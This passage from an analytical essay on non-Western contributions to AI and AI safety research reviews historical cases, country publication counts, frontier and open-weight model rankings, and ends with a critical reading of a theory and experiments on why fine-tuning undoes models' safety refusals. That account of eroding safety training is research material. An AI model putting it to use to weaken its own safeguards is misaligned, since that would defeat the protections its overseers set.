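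The note soon reached readers abroad. Bottou (2013) notes in *In hindsight* that the American Mathematical Society published a translation the same year the note appeared, and that the American mathematician Richard Dudley reviewed it favourably in 1969. According to Gammerman and Vovk, Dudley's review helped Vapnik and Chervonenkis get permission to publish their full proofs in 1971, and the name "Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension" seems to have first appeared in an American conference paper in 1986. ETHW's *Vladimir N. Vapnik*, a biography on an engineering-history site, claims that Vapnik's research was unknown in the West until he moved to the United States. The translation, the review and the 1986 paper show that this is wrong, although many engineers may not have known of his work.

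Vapnik joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1990. *Measures of Complexity* (Vovk, Papadopoulos and Gammerman, 2015) recounts that he then returned to the idea of representing data by similarities between examples and developed the support vector machine, which became a very successful classification method. An American company thus employed him during the more commercial phase of the work. The Soviet Union also benefited, since Chervonenkis helped build a system for estimating gold concentrations at a huge mine in Uzbekistan and shared a state prize for it in 1987.

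### Neural networks in Japan

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a signal. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed an early version in the 1950s, the perceptron, in which only the last layer learned. Shun-ichi Amari took a post at Kyushu University in 1963 and formed a study circle on the perceptron with young mathematicians. He describes their work in Science Portal's *Japan's Top Researcher in Neural Networks*.

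Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a small change to a weight in the middle of the network usually had no effect and didn't show which way to adjust the weight. Amari's units could take any value in between, so a small change in a weight slightly changed the final error. If raising one weight from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.196, the program should raise that weight further. It can work out the right direction for every other weight in the same way. Repeating this for one example after another is called stochastic gradient descent. Developers still train large models with variants of it.

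In 1967, Shun-ichi Amari published a method similar to what was later called backpropagation. His paper appeared in English in an American engineering journal (Kyoto Prize, *Shun-ichi Amari*, 2025), so language can't explain why people overlooked it. BIFOLD, a German AI research institute, attributes the neglect to the computers of the time, which were too weak to apply the method in practice. Other researchers independently arrived at backpropagation nearly twenty years later. Amari says his own theory was "completely forgotten" by then.

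In 2024 the American John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, who works in Canada, won the Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. Amari congratulated them but said the research also had origins in Japan. He also maintains that he published an identical model of memory before Hopfield did, and that Hopfield's paper cited a different article of his. This is Amari's own account, and he describes the later work as rediscovery. His own awards include a pioneer award from the engineering society IEEE in 1992 and the Kyoto Prize in 2025.

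Kunihiko Fukushima did his best-known work at NHK, Japan's public broadcaster. Hsiung (2024), in *Television and the Origins of Visual Pattern Recognition AI in Japan*, traces it to the practical problem of television signals using too much bandwidth. Fukushima thought engineers could leave out whatever the viewer's eye and brain ignored. His colleagues had built a camera that tracked people's gaze, and found that people looking at letters and shapes kept returning to corners and edges. NHK also had money for speculative research. After the 1964 Tokyo Olympics, its leaders believed they had caught up with Western television, and in 1965 they opened a laboratory for basic science.

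An adviser there introduced Fukushima to the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel at Harvard, who had found that some cells in a cat's visual cortex detect simple features and pass them to others that group them. His neocognitron imitates this arrangement. One layer detects small features, such as the point where two strokes meet, all over the image. The next layer responds if a feature appears anywhere within a small area, so it still responds if the feature moves slightly. Further pairs of layers combine these features into larger shapes, until a unit at the end responds to a whole letter A. Fukushima (1980) reported in *Neocognitron* that in a computer simulation the final response did not depend on the pattern's position or on small changes in its shape or size.

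Fukushima published the design in Japanese in 1979 and in English a year later. Hsiung calls it the first deep convolutional neural network, a type that spread widely in the 2010s and is now used to recognise images in phones, cars and medical equipment. Fukushima received a major American award for it only in 2021, according to The Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima* (2021). Hsiung also notes that Fukushima did this work while American investment in AI was falling. Being outside the American funding system may have helped him, because NHK kept paying for research that had become unpopular elsewhere.

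### A primality test from Kanpur

A prime number is a whole number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself. The simplest test tries every possible divisor up to the number's square root, but for a 100-digit number that could take 10⁵⁰ divisions. Much faster tests existed by 2002, but *New Method Said to Solve Key Problem in Math* (Robinson, 2002) reported in the *New York Times* that these had a small chance of giving a wrong answer or none. Nobody had proved, without relying on an unproven conjecture, that a computer could always identify primes in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits.

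Manindra Agrawal, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur, found such a proof with Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena, whom Frontline's *A prime solution* describes as his undergraduate students. They started from a fact about the coefficients of (*x* + 1)*ⁿ* when it is multiplied out. If *n* is prime, every coefficient except the first and last is divisible by *n*, and if *n* is not prime, at least one of the others is not. For *n* = 5, the middle coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which are all divisible by 5. For *n* = 4, they are 4, 6 and 4, and 6 is not divisible by 4.

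This test never fails, but it involves at least 10⁹⁹ coefficients for a 100-digit number. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena shortened it by treating *xʳ* as equal to 1 for a carefully chosen small number *r*, which reduces the expression to *r* terms. This could let some non-prime numbers pass. Their main achievement was to prove that none will if one makes a few preliminary checks and repeats the test with enough other numbers in place of the 1 in the original expression.

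*Primality is in P*, a mailing-list notice by Kurur (2002), reported that the primality test's running time grows at most as the twelfth power of the number of digits, so doubling the digits could multiply the work by 4,096. The result mattered because it answered a theoretical question, although older tests remained more practical.

Recognition came almost at once. *News from India* (Radhakrishnan, Telikepalli and Vinay) dates the email announcing the proof to 4 August 2002, and Robinson's article appeared four days later. According to Rediff's *Agarwal's Method of Testing Primality*, more than 30,000 people downloaded the paper within 24 hours of its appearance on the institute's website. Bornemann's *PRIMES Is in P* (2003) reported that experts became convinced within a few days that the proof was right. Mathematicians in Europe and the United States later developed faster versions.

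### Residual networks in Beijing

In December 2015 Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun, at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They wanted to know why neural networks often got worse when researchers added layers. In one experiment a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one even on the training images, so the problem was not that the larger network had memorised them. This was odd, because the extra layers could in principle have copied their input, and the larger network would then have done as well as the smaller one.

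"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" concluded that ordinary layers find it hard to learn to copy their input. It added a connection that carries a block's input *x* around its layers and adds it to their result *F*(*x*), so the block produces *x* + *F*(*x*). To copy its input, the block only has to make *F*(*x*) zero. With this change, the team trained a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet competition, a leading image-recognition contest. Researchers in Switzerland had published a related design a few months earlier.

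Residual networks are more an engineering design than a theory, though they came from an attempt to explain a failure. The work needed far more computing power than the Moscow or Kanpur proofs, and an American company supplied that power. The researchers published in English and tested the design on a standard set of images, so researchers elsewhere could compare it with their own designs within weeks. Google researchers included residual connections in the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's research laboratory in 2016.

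### What helped the work succeed and spread

| Work | Main resources | Route into English | Time before it spread abroad | Foreign employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC theory (1966) | Mathematics, institute posts | Translation in 1968 | A few years among mathematicians, about twenty in computing | Only later, for support vector machines |
| Amari's training method (1967) | Mathematics, a university post | American journal in 1967 | Nearly twenty years, through independent rediscovery | None |
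| Neocognitron (1979) | Broadcaster's laboratory, computer simulation | Journal article in 1980 | About thirty years before wide use of such networks | None |
| Primality test (2002) | Mathematics, a university post | Written in English | Days | None |
| Residual networks (2015) | Company computers, shared image data | Written in English | Weeks to months | Microsoft |

Strong local mathematics mattered most in Moscow and Kanpur and in Amari's work, while Fukushima relied more on engineering and physiology. Secure jobs look important almost everywhere, because some of the work took years and would have been hard to do on a one-year grant. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked for nearly four years before they had a result for infinitely many rules, on a problem that some colleagues considered already solved. Fukushima took more than a decade to get from television compression to the neocognitron.

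All five pieces of work reached English within about two years, but recognition took from days to decades. Publication in English may have been necessary, but it wasn't enough. The primality test answered a famous question, and other mathematicians could check the proof quickly. Residual networks improved a score that many laboratories were already trying to raise. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had to persuade people that their question was worth asking, and the Japanese ideas became useful only after computers improved.

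New problems seem to win recognition more slowly than answers to old ones. Distant researchers may still contribute to AI safety by noticing new problems, as some people expect, but recognition could come slowly. The Japanese cases also suggest that credit can go to whoever first has the computers to make an idea work. Academic dependency could make either delay worse, although Gnedenko's refusal shows that a powerful establishment at home can also hold back a new theory.

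Only the Beijing group was working for a foreign employer at the time. That fits the argument from access, which is stronger for experiments than for proofs.

### The limits of success stories

These cases show that important theory can come from outside the West. Because they are famous successes and leave out failed attempts, we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

The same problem affects any list of helpful conditions. Suppose 80% of research groups had stable salaries, and salaries made no difference to success. Four successful groups chosen at random would still all have stable salaries 41% of the time, since 0.8⁴ is about 0.41. To learn whether salaries helped, one would also need to know how many of the groups that failed had them.

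Other researchers in Moscow provide a partial comparison. Mark Aizerman's laboratory and the control theorist Yakov Tsypkin worked on learning machines at the same institute as Chervonenkis, with access to much the same mathematics. By Chervonenkis's account, in the mid-1960s they were proving that their methods would eventually learn, without working out how many examples this would take. Aizerman's group did produce other ideas that support vector machines later used, but good conditions evidently didn't lead everyone to the same theory. A fairer test would list every group working on machine learning in, say, 1960, and count how many in each region produced theory that others used.

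Historians can recognise Amari's 1967 work because neural networks later became important. If someone in Tashkent or Lagos had an equally good idea that nobody rediscovered, it would probably not appear in any history of the field.

None of the four cases concerns AI safety. Strangers could also check the results in all four, which they could not do with a new definition of harm. VC theory is relevant to reliability, but its guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. Many safety failures occur when that assumption is false. For example, a model that learned to refuse dangerous requests in English may receive one in another language.

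The cases are also weak evidence about regions with few researchers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis belonged to the vast Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Amari and Fukushima worked in a fast-growing industrial economy. Microsoft funded the Beijing group, and the group's success is not evidence about Chinese safety research today. Kanpur is the closest to such a region, because India was a poor country in 2002. But Agrawal worked in an established computer science department that attracted students able to help solve a famous problem, and many universities in poorer countries have no comparable department.

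## Counts of papers, authors and leading models

Publication counts include ordinary work, which a list of famous successes leaves out. They are crude, since a landmark theorem and a minor test each count as one paper, but they give some idea of how much a few Western laboratories dominate AI safety research. Rankings of AI models are also useful, because much safety research is about the most capable models and the rankings show who builds them.

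### How affiliation counts work

ETO's Research Almanac counts articles by the country of their authors' institutions, not by the authors' nationality. According to ETO's *Documentation*, an article counts once for each country where at least one author's institution is located. An article by two authors who work in Toronto and one who works in Nairobi counts once for Canada and once for Kenya. If the Nairobi author later moves to Toronto, that article still counts for both countries, but her next one counts only for Canada.

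These counts can also overstate a country's contribution, because a minor contributor adds as much to the total as the person who led the work. A total near zero would be good evidence that a country's researchers play little part in the field, but a high total could come from either adapters or co-creators.

### Safety articles by country

For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 AI safety articles with an author in the United States, 6,772 with an author in China and 2,327 with an author in India. In ETO's table of top-cited articles, defined as the most-cited 10% from each publication year, the counts are 1,643, 916 and 100. The American articles make up 21% of all articles and 30% of the top-cited ones, which implies totals of about 56,000 and 5,500, consistent with the 10% definition.

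Dividing the second number by the first gives the proportion of each country's articles that reached the top tenth. ETO lists only the top ten countries in each table, so some of the figures below are limits rather than exact values.

| Country | All safety articles | Top-cited articles | Proportion top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
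| Germany | 2,588 | 264 | 10.2% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| India | 2,327 | 100 | 4.3% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 209 | 14.1% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19.4% |
| France | 1,159 | At most 99 | At most 8.5% |
| Italy | 1,047 | 100 | 9.6% |
| Japan | 931 | At most 99 | At most 10.6% |
| Singapore | At most 931 | 165 | At least 17.7% |
| South Korea | At most 931 | 99 | At least 10.6% |

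American and Chinese articles reach the top tenth at almost the same rate. China clearly contributes to safety research as well as using it, and its large total doesn't come from publishing many little-read articles.

India's rate is less than a third of theirs. Its output grew by 1,481% between 2019 and 2024, but having many recent articles can't explain the low rate because ETO compares each article only with others from the same year. Much of the Indian work may be less useful to other researchers, or they may overlook useful work, as the theory of academic dependency would predict, and citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

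Singapore's rate is at least 17.7%, well above the American one. This is some evidence that a well-funded centre outside the West can get researchers elsewhere to use its work. But Nanyang Technological University alone has authors on 75 of Singapore's 165 top-cited articles, and Singapore gets full credit for articles that foreign colleagues led. Japan is also rich, but its rate is at most 10.6%, so wealth alone doesn't seem to be enough here, just as in the social sciences.

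No African or Latin American country is in either table. This means they all published far fewer safety articles than India, but not necessarily very few, since a country could have had up to 931 without making the list.

### Changes between editions

The United States had a much bigger lead in ETO's earlier figures. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported that 40% of safety articles from 2017 to 2022 had American authors and 12% had Chinese ones. ETO's figures for 2018 to 2023 were 30% and 12%, and its current figures are 21% and 12%. Across the same three sets of figures, the American share of top-cited articles fell from 58% to 44% to 30%, and China's fell from 20% to 18% to 16%.

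The total for American safety articles fell from about 13,500 in the second edition (30% of roughly 45,000) to 11,829 in the latest. It should have risen, because the latest edition drops 2018 and adds 2024, and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024. Something in the data or the method must have changed, so the fall isn't evidence that American safety research has collapsed.

Missing affiliations may be part of the explanation. An article that doesn't list its authors' institutions still counts towards ETO's world total, but not towards any country's. The shares of the ten leading countries now add up to 57%, so at least two-fifths of the articles have no recorded author in any of the ten. Some of these articles come from other countries, and some don't list affiliations. If more articles now lack affiliations, every country's share would shrink even if its researchers published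 as much as before.

The ratio between two countries is safer to use if the gaps affect both about equally. The American share was 3.3 times China's in the first edition, 2.5 times in the second and about 1.7 times in the latest. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, while American output grew by 66%. China has probably been catching up, although these editions can't show how quickly.

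### A broad definition and a single language

ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal harmful side effects in real-world conditions. This covers bias, explainability and resistance to malicious inputs as well as alignment. ETO staff labelled a sample of articles by this definition, and ETO then built a classifier to label the rest. The totals are therefore estimates, and they would be far smaller if "AI safety" meant only the risks of advanced systems.

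The definition is particularly unsuitable for counting theory. It normally excludes research agendas and theoretical arguments about what fairness or ethics consists of. ETO also considers an article less likely to qualify if it mainly reframes a problem or defines questions for future research. Yet local knowledge seems most likely to improve theory through these kinds of contributions. An article that measured bias in one company's chatbot would probably count, but an article that argued for measuring economic catastrophe as a share of GDP might not.

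ETO also counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Its collection contains few publications in Chinese because Chinese policies have made the data hard to obtain. ETO warns against drawing firm conclusions about China's overall output. The English requirement could also exclude work in Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese.

But language doesn't explain all of the American lead. In both earlier editions, ETO found that Chinese authors were less prevalent relative to American authors in safety research than in AI research overall. Both counts included only articles with English titles or abstracts, so missing Chinese-language work shouldn't have distorted the comparison much unless Chinese researchers are more likely to write in Chinese about safety than about other AI topics.

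### The frontier laboratories' share of safety papers

A 2026 classification of papers is a better guide to the influence of particular companies than counts by country, which are a poor one. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

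This classification defines safety much more narrowly than ETO's does, with separate categories for fairness and ethics, and for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. Some of the socioeconomic harms that Segun and colleagues include in their African agenda would therefore not count as safety here.

Of the safety papers at these conferences, 657 were about interpretability and 457 were about training methods for alignment. Only 27, or 1.2%, were about agent foundations, the most abstract kind of safety theory, which studies how goal-directed agents reason and act. The argument about why an agent would disable its off switch belongs to this area. Other categories also contain some theory, so the total for safety theory is higher than 27.

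Of the 2,328 safety papers, 107 have authors from Google DeepMind, 74 from OpenAI and 51 from Anthropic. These add up to 232, or about 10% of the total. The real share is lower if any papers have authors from more than one of the three companies. But the search probably missed about 10% of affiliations, which would raise the upper limit to around 11%.

The companies led fewer papers still, with Google DeepMind leading 42 of its 107. MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, led 48, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46, although the rules for naming a leader were looser for non-profit bodies than for companies. Only about a quarter of the safety papers had a confirmed link to any of the listed safety organisations, training programmes or funders. Most of the field's growth at these conferences comes from people outside those groups. The classification doesn't give their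 countries, so many of them could be at Western universities, in cities such as Pittsburgh or Zurich.

A tenth of the papers is a long way from a monopoly. But authorship understates how much these companies shape the field, for several reasons:

- Much of their safety work appears in technical reports, blog posts and documents that accompany new models, and conference counts leave all of this out. Some of it never becomes public.
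- The safety policies in which OpenAI and Anthropic define catastrophic harm are not conference papers either, yet researchers elsewhere use these definitions or argue with them.
- Company staff often advise on papers that other people lead. At least some of the 65 papers on which Google DeepMind appears without leading are probably of this kind.
- A paper from Hanoi that tests a Californian explanation on a Californian model counts as independent of the companies if none of their staff are authors.

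Article counts can be a misleading measure of influence on AI safety research. ETO credits the German engineering firm Bosch with 93 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in ETO's top ten companies, so each had at most 76, the total for the Chinese company Baidu in tenth place. Yet few people would say that Bosch has influenced what safety researchers worry about more than OpenAI has.

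Citations give a better idea of influence. The company at the top of ETO's ranking, apparently Google, has 363 articles with an average of 199.5 citations each, compared with 48.1 for American articles in general. About a third of its articles are among the top-cited. Tsinghua University has the most top-cited articles of any organisation, 145, but they make up a quarter of its total. Among Chinese companies, Tencent has 162 safety articles and Alibaba has 125, compared with Meta's 124.

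One could better measure the laboratories' influence by taking a sample of safety papers, identifying the main idea each one tests or extends, and recording who first published it. If three companies wrote a tenth of the papers but supplied the main idea for half of them, most other authors would be adapters in the sense used here, including most of those in America.

### Machine-learning conferences by country

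Figures for whole conferences are broken down by country, but they cover every subject in machine learning. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 12,046 entries for China, 9,058 for the United States, 1,120 for South Korea, 1,044 for the United Kingdom, 924 for Germany and 777 for Singapore. These entries appear to count authors, not papers, since the overview lists only 5,275 accepted papers. A paper with twenty authors in Shanghai would add twenty to China's total, so the count favors countries with large research teams.

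Singapore has more entries than Canada or Australia, despite its far smaller population. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) also found that China had become the largest contributor, and that Singapore, Hong Kong, South Korea and Japan were among the places catching up with the leaders. It describes Europe as specialising in explainable AI, the subject in its analysis closest to safety. A companion piece, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), singles out a university in Abu Dhabi that opened only in 2019. Money and deliberate policy can evidently create a research centre within a few years.

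The counting method can change which country leads. Suppose a conference accepts three papers, one written jointly by three Chinese universities and two each written by a single American university. If every institution on a paper gets a full point, China has three points and the United States has two. If the institutions on a paper split one point, China has one and the United States still has two.

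Something similar happened with ICLR 2026, held in Rio de Janeiro. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* describes an analysis of more than 5,000 papers by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy. When every institution on a paper received a full point, mainland China had about 44% of the total among the top 50 institutions and the United States about 32%. When institutions shared the credit for each paper, the two countries were nearly tied, with 28.1% for China and 28.3% for the United States. The second pair of figures seems to cover all institutions, not just the top 50, so the counting method may not explain the whole change.

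The headline quotes a Silicon Valley entrepreneur who joked that AI research was "basically a Chinese racket" if you counted Hong Kong, Singapore and Chinese-American researchers along with mainland China. He conflated where researchers work with their ancestry, but the American totals do include many people who learned their mathematics in other countries, and none of these sources reports how many.

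China's lead is larger in AI publications as a whole. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, divides credit for joint papers between countries. On this measure, China's share rose from under 5% in 2000 to nearly 36% in 2025, while the combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57% to less than 25%. China has also recently had the largest share of highly cited AI publications, although Hung cautions that citations measure influence rather than quality.

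So China accounts for a smaller share of safety research than of AI research generally. A shortage of skilled researchers can't be the main reason, given how many Chinese papers these conferences accept. Priorities, funding, or a habit of calling similar work by another name may explain more. For most of Africa and Latin America, a shortage of researchers remains a plausible explanation, since neither region has a country among the eight that Paper Copilot lists.

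### Who builds the most capable models

Western dominance is much clearer in the models themselves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Difficult tests give more information about the strongest models, and Epoch estimates difficulty from the results rather than by judgement. It chose an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

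American companies have held the lead since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for about a year, according to Epoch AI, and no later model has led for even a third as long. The lead then passed between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Google DeepMind is based in London, one of the main centres, though, and Epoch AI lists it under the United Kingdom in at least one table. It would still be a Western laboratory.

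Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, in September 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took the top two places in Hong's (2026) test of office tasks, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

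The best Chinese models have been some way behind the best American ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 in a table from Epoch AI. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between the two models is equal to about seven months of progress. No model from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia has come near the top score.

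Researchers at a company with a high-scoring model get the first chance to study any new behaviour that appears at that level of ability, often months before anyone outside can use the model, but a high score doesn't make the company good at safety theory.

### How far open-weight models lag

The delay before an open-weight model matches closed ones roughly measures how long outsiders must wait to examine the internals of an equally capable model.

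Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, explains one way to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. He takes an open-weight model's score, finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as high, and counts the days since. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and it scored 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

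The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so any single measurement depends heavily on its date. Most of the models in Raschka's comparison were two to six months behind when they were released. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention in early 2025, was 130 days behind.

Average lags are steadier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about three months for October 2025. Epoch AI later found an average lag of four months since January 2026, equal to eight points on its index.

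The lag can be longer on tests of particular abilities, such as cyberattack skills, which are especially relevant to safety. In August 2026, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* reported that the United Kingdom's AI safety institute estimated the lag in these skills at four to seven months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model in this area, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

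All these figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for well-known tests, which would make the models look closer to the frontier than they are. The gap may also widen soon. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a forecast that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because their developers were losing access to advanced chips and American companies were making it harder for others to train models on the answers of American ones. A week later, Raschka still measured a gap of about three months.

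Chinese developers lead in open-weight models. The research firm RedMonk concluded in September 2026 that the largest and most capable of these models were almost all Chinese, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese news report from @IT. In Raschka's comparison, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, about three months further behind than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

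Western companies also use Chinese models, which makes them consumers in the same sense as a ministry in Nairobi that uses American ones. @IT cites an estimate that on OpenRouter, a service offering access to many models, the Chinese share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all businesses, since many companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

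For a safety researcher in Accra, this weakens the argument from access. If a troubling property depends on general ability, it should appear in a downloadable model about three to seven months after it appears in a closed one. Theory often takes years, so that delay may not matter much. Lack of access to the closed model would matter more if the property came from one company's training method, because open-weight models might never have it. She would also be relying on Chinese companies to keep releasing their weights.

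She may not be able to run the model, either. @IT describes Kimi K3, a predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as too large to run locally in practice. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. If that is still true, a researcher with one good computer might be up to a year behind the frontier, and a university with a large cluster would be only a few months behind.

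### No count of safety theory by country

No published count of safety theory by country appears to exist. ETO gives countries, but its definition of safety leaves out much theory. The 2026 classification has a category for agent foundations but doesn't give countries. Neither source has the data needed to test one disputed claim, that researchers outside the West produce a smaller share of safety theory than of other safety research.

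The 27 papers on agent foundations are too few for sorting them by country to help much. If researchers in Southeast Asia produced 5% of all such work, there would still be about a 25% chance (0.95²⁷) that none of 27 randomly chosen papers came from them. Finding none could therefore easily be chance, and wouldn't prove that the region does no theory.

A useful count would need a larger sample that included preprints, workshop papers, essays and work in other languages. Readers would have to judge whether each piece offered a general explanation of why systems are safe or unsafe. They could then record where the lead author worked and studied, which would show how much of the Western total came from migrants. To identify co-creators, they would also have to check whether researchers in other regions had built on the work. Such a count would still miss work that the frontier laboratories do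 not publish.

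## Safety theories from Asia, Africa and Latin America

To judge whether an idea is right or has changed anyone's research, we have to read individual works rather than count publications, and ask where the question came from, who designed the research and who has used the result.

The most developed safety theory from these regions comes from a group at Peking University that has tried to explain why safety training wears off so easily. Other Chinese researchers have proposed broad frameworks for keeping AI safe as it becomes more capable. Writers who draw on African and Latin American thought have tended to ask what safety should protect.

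### Why safety training wears off

A model gets most of its abilities from pre-training, its initial training on text, and learns to refuse dangerous requests from a far smaller set of fine-tuning examples. Several groups had found that a little more fine-tuning could undo these refusals, sometimes even when the new examples were harmless. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed that this happens because a fine-tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training, much as a stretched spring returns to its old length. They call this tendency elasticity.

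Ji and colleagues treat training as a form of data compression. Suppose a program uses a model's next-word predictions to store a text in as few bits as possible. If the model gave the correct word a probability of *p*, the program needs −log₂ *p* bits to record it, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. The better the model predicts the text, the smaller the file. Ji and colleagues therefore measure how well a model has learned a dataset by the compression rate, the compressed size divided by the original size.

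They represent each dataset as a branching tree. Every response is a string of zeros and ones, and each digit selects a branch. A branch's weight shows how often responses follow it. If a model learns several datasets together, each branch's weight is the average of its weights in those datasets, weighted by dataset size. A large dataset therefore influences the model much more than a small one.

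The theorem concerns a large pre-training set *D*₁, a small alignment set *D*₂, and a still smaller set *D*₃ that somebody adds later. Let *k* be the size of *D*₁ divided by the size of *D*₂, and let *l* be the size of *D*₃ divided by the size of *D*₂. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalised compression rates of the first two sets, each of which is a constant minus the ordinary rate. For very large *k* and very small *l*, the theorem states that

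*d*γ₂/*dl* = Θ(*k* · *d*γ₁/*dl*)

The symbol Θ means that the two sides are of the same order, so they can differ by a constant factor. As *D*₃ grows, the model's fit to the alignment set should change roughly *k* times as fast as its fit to the pre-training set. The result rests on these assumptions:

- All text consists of zeros and ones.
- A finite model learns only the top layers of a tree, and a larger model learns more layers.
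- The three datasets have distinct and independent distributions.
- In each dataset, the probabilities of different responses follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare.
- The model learns all three datasets together.

Suppose that the pre-training set has 10 million passages and the alignment set has 10,000, so *k* is 1,000. If adding 100 new passages increases the storage needed for pre-training text by 0.0001 bits per word, the storage needed for alignment text should change by about 0.1 bits per word. Ji and colleagues interpret this change as a loss. A typical 50-word passage of pre-training text would become only about 0.3% less likely, but a 50-word refusal would need five more bits, which makes it 32 times less likely. The 0.0001 is invented, and the constant factor could make the 0.1 several times larger or smaller.

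Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. A pull stretches the softer spring further, and stiffness times stretch is the same for both. In their analogy, dataset size corresponds to stiffness.

The last assumption doesn't match normal practice, because developers fine-tune a model after pre-training instead of mixing the two datasets. Suppose that a dangerous request is refused in 5% of the relevant pre-training passages and in all of the alignment passages. With *k* at 1,000, a model trained on both together would refuse only 5.1% of the time. Fine-tuned models can refuse far more often, so the order of training clearly matters, and the theorem leaves it out.

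The 2024 version of the proof also contains a mistake that changes the theorem's meaning. For any response, let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be its probabilities in the pre-training and alignment sets, scaled so that the average in each set is 1. When *D*₃ begins to grow, the rate of change for the pre-training set is the average of *x*₁/(*kx*₁ + *x*₂), minus 1/(*k* + 1). The rate for the alignment set is the same, except that *x*₂ replaces *x*₁ in the numerator.

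Multiplying the first rate by *k* and adding the second gives zero, because the fractions add up to (*kx*₁ + *x*₂)/(*kx*₁ + *x*₂), which is 1, and the subtracted terms also add up to 1. The alignment set's rate therefore changes exactly *k* times as fast as the pre-training set's, in the opposite direction. The printed proof drops *x*₂ from a denominator. The missing term is as large as the answer, so the proof shows both rates rising.

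A higher normalised rate should mean better compression, because it is a constant minus the ordinary rate, but Ji and colleagues read it as worse. By their own formula, the alignment text becomes slightly easier to compress, because unrelated data evens out the pre-training distribution that dominates the mixture. The factor of *k* still holds after these corrections, but the algebra doesn't show that alignment wears off, so the evidence for that has to come from the experiments.

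### The experiments on elasticity

The first experiment tested whether a model is easier to pull back towards pre-training than to push further away. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three of Meta's Llama models on a dataset in three equal stages, saving a copy after each stage. They then trained later copies on answers from earlier ones, and earlier copies on answers from later ones, and compared the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the text it is learning. If models resist alignment, training later copies on earlier answers should give the lower loss.

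These are the losses for training between the first and third copies, with the backward direction first:

| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

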